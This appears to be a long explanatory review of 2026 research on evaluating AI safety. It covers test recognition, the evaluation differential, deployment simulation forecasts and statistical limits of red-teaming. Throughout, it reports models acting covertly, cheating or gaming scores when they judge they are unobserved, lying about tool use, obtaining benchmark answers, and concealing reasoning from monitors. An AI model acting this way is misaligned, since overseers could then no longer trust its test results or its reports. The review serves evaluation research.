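Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether developers could use instructions to make a model help users check its answers when it otherwise didn't. They collected 180 conversations with three models in four setups and rated each conversation from 0 to 2 for this help. The instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. With about 15 conversations for each model in each setup, the study could have missed a small effect on GPT-4o, but not one as large as Claude's. A hospital that switched models and kept its instructions could lose this safeguard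 without noticing.

The audit is less convincing as a judgement of the benchmarks, because many were never meant to cover conversations and the researchers chose the eight features partly from their own earlier work. But it does show that a high score on all 16 benchmarks would leave important questions about a deployed system unanswered.

Coverage is also poor for the most severe risks. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of behaviour that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown or copying itself to other computers. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole behaviour, and whether its findings would hold in real use. No study got a high rating on the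 last question. Common weaknesses included artificial scenarios and narrow samples of models or tasks. The raters also considered whether a model might have recognised that it was being tested.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence for it is limited, not that it is unlikely. They searched for studies only up to August 2025, so their conclusion doesn't cover today's much more capable models. They also point out that better evidence may be impossible to gather responsibly, because the most realistic test of whether an AI system can copy itself across the internet and evade its developers would be to let it try.

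## What if the model can tell a test from real use?

Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them, and some behave differently as a result. This ability is called test recognition, or evaluation awareness. Ecologists never had to correct for this, because measuring a chemical's toxicity doesn't change it.

Test recognition is a different problem from ordinary distribution shift. Reweighting works only if the model behaves the same way with each kind of user in the test as in real use, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently.

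Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Evaluation Differential* that, for safety claims, it matters only that the test setting affects the model's behaviour, whatever the mechanism. The model doesn't have to be conscious or have a plan for this to happen.

### How often models recognise tests

Conventional tests are very easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in tests and in real ChatGPT conversations. They gave each transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test. They also used AI monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (one that checks whether a model acts against people's wishes) and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will check its work.

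| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against people) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
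| OpenAI's private coding test | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| OpenAI's private question test | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

The figures near 100% show how well GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use when asked directly and given the whole transcript. They don't show that it makes this distinction while working. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

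Even so, the gap is large enough to make a test useless in the worst case. Suppose a model misbehaved whenever it judged that it was in real use, and its judgments were as accurate as those of the copies of GPT-5.2. It would misbehave in about 95% of real conversations but in only one of 10,000 runs of the scheming tests.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for this in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between reading an input and writing a reply. Anthropic trained one copy of its model Claude to describe the activations in words and another to reconstruct them from the description. Training favoured descriptions that made the reconstruction accurate.

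These descriptions showed signs that Claude recognized a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the coding test, compared with under 1% of real chats. The same signs appeared in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, such as deleting important files, although Claude never said it suspected a test in those runs. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, one description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

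The descriptions can be wrong and sometimes mention details that aren't in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The difference between 26% and under 1% is more reliable than either number, because errors that were equally common everywhere could not produce that difference.

Other methods also find internal signs that models recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of each of six models to separate test prompts from real ones. At each model's best layer, the classifier achieved an AUC above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This result is modest, and the classifiers may be detecting only that test prompts are worded differently, not that the models treat them as tests.

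Test recognition seems to be increasing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from recognizing almost no tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does in real use. To find out whether recognising a test affects behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model recognises it while keeping the task the same.

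OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained models not to act covertly. The training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4% of test runs, but o3 also became more likely to say that it was in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being in a test, and less common when they introduced such reasoning. Recognising the test therefore affected the safety score, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

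The increase in runs where o3 said it was being tested can explain only a small part of the fall in covert actions. These runs rose from 2.3% to 4.5% of the total, while covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in all the additional runs, they would account for only 2.2 of the 12.6 points. Tests that o3 recognized without saying so could account for more.

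A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that the effect can differ sharply between successive models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, spent only a couple of days on it, and deliberately picked a prompt change that had looked revealing before.

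Developers' own reports often leave out how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a review of the model's internals linked test recognition to a specific choice the model made. For three earlier models, this figure was 32% to 36%. But the safety report gives little or no estimate of how the recognition changed those choices, or even whether it made them better or worse, so a reader can't correct the audit's results for it.

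*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that recognising a test may also make a model behave worse, because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Recognition can distort measures of ability too. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test of web research and obtained the test's answers, so its score didn't measure only research skill.

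The best evidence against assuming that models look safer in tests than they are in real use comes from OpenAI. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents on long tasks that ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction and a wrong purpose shifted them in the other. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

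For example, a model that finds a locked file during a test might infer that the tester wants to see how resourceful it is, and so break a rule it would follow in real use. This could also help explain why a single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, because that line identified the test as a benchmark and also described what it measured. Hsu and Arnesen compared similar situations, not identical ones, so part of the gap they found may have arisen because the tests were harder.

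These experiments show that recognizing a test can greatly change a model's safety score, but not whether it will raise or lower a new model's score.

### The evaluation differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use the evaluation differential:

Evaluation differential = rate in test-like settings − rate in realistic settings

Both rates must be for the same behaviour on the same tasks, scored by the same rules. Otherwise, a stricter judge in one setting would look like a change in the model's behaviour. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model may flatter users equally in both settings but deceive them only in one.

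An average score can't reveal the differential. Suppose a benchmark includes a test-like and a realistic version of each task and reports only the average score. Model A is always safe in the test-like versions and never in the realistic ones. Model B is safe half the time in both. Both models score 50%, and repeating the benchmark would not separate them, but the differential is 100 percentage points for A and zero for B.

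This benchmark's designers could easily fix the problem by publishing the two halves separately. Conventional benchmarks can't be fixed this way because they have no realistic half.

The paper's worked example shows what this can do to a safety limit. A tester finds scheming in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use will be no higher than 10%. Suppose other evidence suggests that the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, so the differential is −20. Then

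Rate in use = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The model passes the test comfortably, but in real use it schemes two and a half times as often as the limit allows. A differential of −5 points would be enough to use up the whole margin. The 20 points are invented, and in practice the hard part is estimating the real differential.

To estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose building a realistic version of each task and running the same model on both versions. People who don't know which version is which would try to tell them apart, to check whether the two really differ. The testers would then remove possible giveaways one at a time to see which affect behaviour. A model may notice signs that people miss, so it may be able to tell the versions apart even when people can't.

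### Which safety claims survive

Some claims hold up even if the model recognised the test, while others need evidence about the differential:

| Claim | What the test supports |
|---|---|
| The model is able to do this | The claim holds for the conditions of the test, but not how often it will happen in use |
| It misbehaves no more often in use than in the test | The claim holds if the test setting makes misbehaviour more likely |
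| It misbehaves in 5% of real cases | Only a range, or a one-sided limit if the direction of the differential is known |
| It misbehaves in at most 10% of real cases | The claim fails if the test suppresses misbehaviour by more than the margin |
| Any claim about use where nobody can build a realistic version of the task | Unknown until there is better evidence |

Vishwarupe and colleagues would accept the claim that covert actions fell under test conditions after the training by OpenAI and Apollo Research. They would withhold the claim that the models are equally honest in real use until someone compares the two settings. Suppressing a model's reasoning about tests is informative, but tests differ from real use in many other ways.

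A good score is hardest to trust on tests for deception and hidden abilities, because a model that conceals something has the most reason to do so when it thinks it is being watched. A test for factual errors has less of this problem, unless the model takes more care when it expects to be graded.

### What black-box tests cannot rule out

In black-box testing, a tester sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves limits on what such testing can show about a model that behaves exactly like a safe one unless a hidden condition holds. The condition is rare in tests but common in use, and the tester has no inputs from real use.

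The condition could be that an input doesn't look like a test, but it could also be something ordinary, such as the weather. In one of Srivastava's examples, developers test a self-driving car almost entirely without snow and then sell it to someone in a snowy region.

If a tester draws m inputs at random from the test, then for the safe model or the unsafe one, the average error in the estimated risk is at least

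(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Here ε is the share of test inputs that meet the condition, δ is the share in real use, and L is how much worse the unsafe behaviour is on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the condition holds for 1 in 1,000 test inputs and half of real ones, and L is 1. After 100 tests, the minimum error is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 11 percentage points, however the tester analyses the results. After 2,996 tests, it falls to 0.6 points, and there is a 95% chance that at least one test input has met the condition. If 1 in a million test inputs meets the condition, reaching that 95% chance takes about 3 million tests.

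Testers can also choose each question based on earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help in the worst case, where the inputs that meet the condition follow no pattern a tester could discover. But the minimum error proved for this case is at most 0.025 percentage points when 1 in 1,000 inputs meets the condition, and an error that small matters mainly for catastrophic harms. Real conditions, such as snow or an exam-like format, follow patterns that a good tester can look for.

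Another proof uses assumptions from cryptography to show that a model could contain a condition that no tester could find in a practical amount of time. Someone would have to build the condition in and keep the key secret, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such a model.

Srivastava recommends adding other safeguards, including monitoring during use and methods that look inside the model. A tester with access to the internals no longer has to find the condition by chance, but does need a detector that recognises it accurately. If the detector is right 90% of the time, both when the condition is present and when it is absent, then by the formula about 62,000 inputs from real use and the same number from the test are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

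That comparison overstates the benefit of looking inside the model, because the tester who does so also gets inputs from real use. In Srivastava's setting, a black-box tester with those inputs could simply score the model's outputs, and by a standard formula, about 740 outputs would be enough for the same precision. Most of the advantage therefore comes from access to realistic inputs. The theorems describe testers who lack such inputs, which is a problem of missing overlap, and they don't show that black-box testing fails for every tester.

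### Making tests harder to recognise

More realistic tests can make a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested, and the most realistic approach is to have it answer real past conversations. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also lists keeping information about evaluations out of training data and directly suppressing the model's recognition of tests.

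A test can still be useful if the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the test environment. If an odd request makes a model suspicious in a test, it will probably do the same in deployment, so the test still represents real use. Suspicion caused by an artificial file system is a problem because real users don't have one. The researchers took tasks from AISI's own everyday use of Claude Code, a coding agent, so that they could study the effects of the task and the environment separately.

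Developers can check how realistic a test is by comparing how often a model says it is being tested during the test and during real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates for the model Beam, except on a test of attempts to get past its safeguards. A higher rate in a test is a sign that the test looks artificial. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, as the report notes.

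For the same reason, training a model to stop mentioning tests would be a bad solution. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that it could remove the visible sign that the model has recognised a test without removing the change in its behaviour. The developer would then know less about how the model behaves in real use.

A model's written output is also becoming a less reliable guide to what it has worked out. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

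AISI measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Noticing that a prompt looks like a test is probably much easier than solving a 40-minute problem, so a model like this would not need to write down that it had noticed. Testers who count how often models write that they suspect a test will therefore miss more of these suspicions over time, and will have to rely more on comparing models' behaviour in tests and in real use.

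## How well can misbehaviour in use be forecast before release?

For common kinds of misbehaviour in chat, a developer can usually forecast the rate to within a factor of two to five before releasing a model. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, whose researchers had unreleased models respond to real past conversations, a method called deployment simulation. Failures too rare to appear in those conversations are much harder to forecast, because researchers have to extrapolate from less risky prompts.

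### Replaying old conversations

Suppose the public is using GPT-5.2, and OpenAI wants to know how often the next model, GPT-5.4, will misbehave in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Choose messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply, using software that imitates ChatGPT.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
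4. Fix the instructions by which an AI judge will recognise each kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate in the replies as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same judge to real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the rates.

For an ordinary safety test, testers usually write or pick prompts that seem likely to cause trouble. A random sample of real conversations has roughly the right mix of users and topics, so testers don't need to reweight it. It also includes requests that no tester would have thought of. But the simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would have responded to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

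The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business customers, developers who access the models through their own software, and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts don't cover requests such as explaining an uploaded contract.

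The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts. The same AI judge scored both the simulated and the real replies, which makes the two rates comparable but can hide the judge's errors. If the judge missed half of all lies, both the forecast and the measured rate would be halved, and the forecast would still look accurate.

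### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine kinds of harmful content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

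Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were for extremism. No model produced any extremist content on that test, so the test predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The simulation's success on extremism also rested on very few replies. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6. In a sample of 200,000, the simulated increase is one extra reply. The simulation was probably better at predicting direction, but 13 cases are too few to show by how much.

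### How close were the forecast rates?

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
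| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases it covers, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 7 or 15. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of two of the real rate and 19 were within a factor of five. The five that missed by more than a factor of two were all too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

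By median error, the simulation did about as well as the simplest possible forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, which was also off by about 1.5-fold. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across three releases, but this mostly reflects how much the 20 kinds of misbehaviour differ in frequency. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change.

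The researchers had said in advance that they would test whether the simulation beat the no-change forecast, and overall it did not. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). Three kinds dominated the result because the scoring rule gave most weight to frequent misbehaviour and large misses. The simulation's forecasts were far more accurate than the no-change forecast for lying about tools, but far less accurate for inventing facts and calculator hacking.

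The simulation was closer than a no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is certain to be wrong when the rate changes, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. Still, OpenAI could have learned from the simulation that lying about tools was about to triple, which a no-change forecast could never have shown. That warning may be more useful than slightly smaller errors on misbehaviour that stayed the same.

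The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 cases per 100,000, which would have led a developer relying on it to think the problem was solved. Instead, the rate tripled to 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times the forecast.

The simulation was better for discovering this behaviour than for forecasting its rate. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it in simulated conversations before that release. This is only one example, though, and the behaviour was fairly common. In about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming the audit detects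 anything that occurs at least ten times.

### When did the researchers make the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the results could not have influenced the forecasts. But the April forecasts don't fully show what OpenAI could have predicted before the release.

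The revision affected one of the main comparisons. The researchers forecast rates from the challenging prompts by comparing earlier models' scores on those prompts with the same models' real rates. The simulation's March forecasts were more accurate than these estimates for 7 of 9 kinds of harmful content, a result that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The April forecasts were more accurate for 8 of 9 (p = 0.006). The researchers then corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates, which reduced the simulation's lead to 6 of 9 (p = 0.047). They also corrected a copying error that had made the no-change forecast look worse. They disclosed both errors, which had favoured their own method.

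### Why did some forecasts miss?

A forecast can fail because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't work like the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. Suppose it misbehaves 30 times per 100,000 in real use, 10 times when it replays its own conversations, and 8 times when it replays the older GPT-5.2 conversations. The simulation then makes the forecast too low by a factor of 3, and the change in conversations lowers it by a further factor of 1.25.

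For the real forecasts, the test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect test environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold rather than 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed the problem.

The conversations may have mattered so little because they had only a few months to change between the releases of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and people used the two models in similar ways. Even so, a single model's misbehaviour rates often varied more during its months in use than from one model to the next. Replaying only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts. However, OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those months, which could explain some of the variation.

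Models' ability to recognise tests seems to have caused few problems. A copy of GPT-5.2 classed 5.12% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones and nearly all conventional tests. GPT-5.2 also claimed to be in an alignment test less often in the simulation (0.007%) than in real use (0.018%). One commenter in an online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues suggested that tool errors make models suspicious and that the basic simulation had fewer such errors.

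These figures come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect that the earlier replies don't match its own style.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying is harder for agents because what an agent does next depends on what its tools return. If an unreleased model tries to delete a file during a simulation, the tester can't let it delete the real one. Rebuilding every website, database and folder as it was months ago is usually impractical too.

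OpenAI had a second AI model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions of employees using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They gave the second model the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only network access. If the agent ran the same command as in the original session, the second model could return the same result.

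To check how realistic this was, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of this extra information and 49.5% when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. A better judge might still see a difference, and small differences that no judge notices could affect an agent's behaviour.

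When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. OpenAI says they matched "just about, within error bars". The researchers also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's real rates. The evidence is therefore weaker for agents than for chat, where the researchers checked forecasts for new models against what happened.

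OpenAI has also begun to track the gap between agents' behaviour in conventional tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen report.

### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Outside researchers can't use this method as OpenAI does, because companies don't share their users' conversations. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Forecasts from the public conversations also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

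Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used public chats that were two or three years old to forecast how often five models would misbehave. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is surprisingly good for chats that old. But for six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the average error was about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few very large misses could produce an average like that, but larger errors make sense for agents' work because most of the sampled chats were short. About two thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

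Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which the judge used to spot dishonesty. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The effect was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, presumably because a judge can't easily tell that a model is hiding doubts without seeing its reasoning.

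Researchers can also use public chats to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked an OpenAI model to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models through invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. This might mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as inventing facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

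### What does a test without failures prove?

Deployment simulation measures only behaviour that appears in the sample. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a service handled a billion messages a day, almost 5,000 of them could contain a kind of failure that never appeared in the simulation.

If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is

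(1 − p)^n

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 300,000 times in 100 million uses.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how many tests it takes to keep the chance of missing a failure rate below 5%. The last column shows how often a model with that failure rate would get a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests:

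| True failure rate | Tests needed | Chance of no failures on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for the first row only. A perfect score on AdvBench shows that the failure rate is probably below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. Kaur wants developers to report that limit instead of just saying they saw no harmful replies.

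Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. They are useful for common failures but provide almost no evidence about rare ones. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 tests without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that probability only to 44%.

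The number of prompts can also exaggerate how much a test shows. Many test sets contain rewordings of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With m versions of each request and a correlation of ρ between the results, a standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose a test uses 3,000 prompts, made up of ten versions of each scenario, and results for versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. If the test finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.19% instead of 0.1%.

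Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts can get harmful replies from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If they get none from a model, the odds that it is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much in Kaur's comparison between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the team can also get harmful replies from 85% of safe models, getting none lowers the odds only by a factor of 1.5. A developer has to try the team on a model known to be unsafe to learn its success rate against unsafe models. Kaur writes that companies routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

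None of these calculations corrects for differences between the inputs used in testing and those a model receives in use. Kaur found that prompts in two popular test sets resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble real users' messages. This may not matter for a test of deliberate attacks, since real attackers' messages could look like the test prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

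### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A model that refuses a request once may comply if someone asks often enough. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to learn something from tests that the model passes. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability of a harmful reply, either by asking many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence. Then they look at how the risk from the single worst prompt grows as the number of prompts increases. They found that it often follows this pattern:

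log(1/p) = C × n^(−k)

Here p is the probability that the worst of n prompts gets a harmful reply, and the researchers estimate C and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Under this formula, log(1/p) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst one succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, while the worst in a typical batch of 100 succeeds once in a million. In base-10 logarithms, log(1/p) has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the method assumes that it will keep falling by a third:

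| Number of prompts | log(1/p) | Success rate of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

No prompt in the test looked dangerous, but the developer should expect that 100,000 prompts will include one that triggers misbehaviour about once in 60 tries. This forecast is based on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of rare floods.

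Small risks also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a test of 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were off by about 50-fold on average, so some must have been off by far more. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

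Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with full replies, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether any prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. For the worst instructions, these forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

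Measuring such small probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly takes a very large number of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer, called importance sampling. The researchers steer the model toward harmful replies and then correct for the steering. If steering makes a reply 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a reply. This gives better estimates of the risk for each test prompt, which a tester can use in Jones and colleagues' method.

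### When the riskiest prompts are missing from the test

The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the test and that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts in use. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares it to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how a forecast can be wrong, because in summer many lakes have a layer where the temperature suddenly drops, which shallow measurements would miss.

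Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain how a forecast can underestimate a language model's misbehaviour. Suppose one prompt in 100 million belongs to a rare kind that usually gets past the safeguards. A test with a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while 10 billion prompts in use will contain about 100. The riskiest prompts in the test are only the riskiest of the ordinary kinds, so extending a line through them gives a forecast that is far too low.

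They tried the method on WildChat prompts labelled "toxic", forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example, which they chose because the error was large. The models were fairly small and the failure was mild, so the size of the error may not apply elsewhere. But Jones and colleagues' forecasts had been too high more often than too low, and these were all too low, so a developer can't rely on the method to overestimate the risk.

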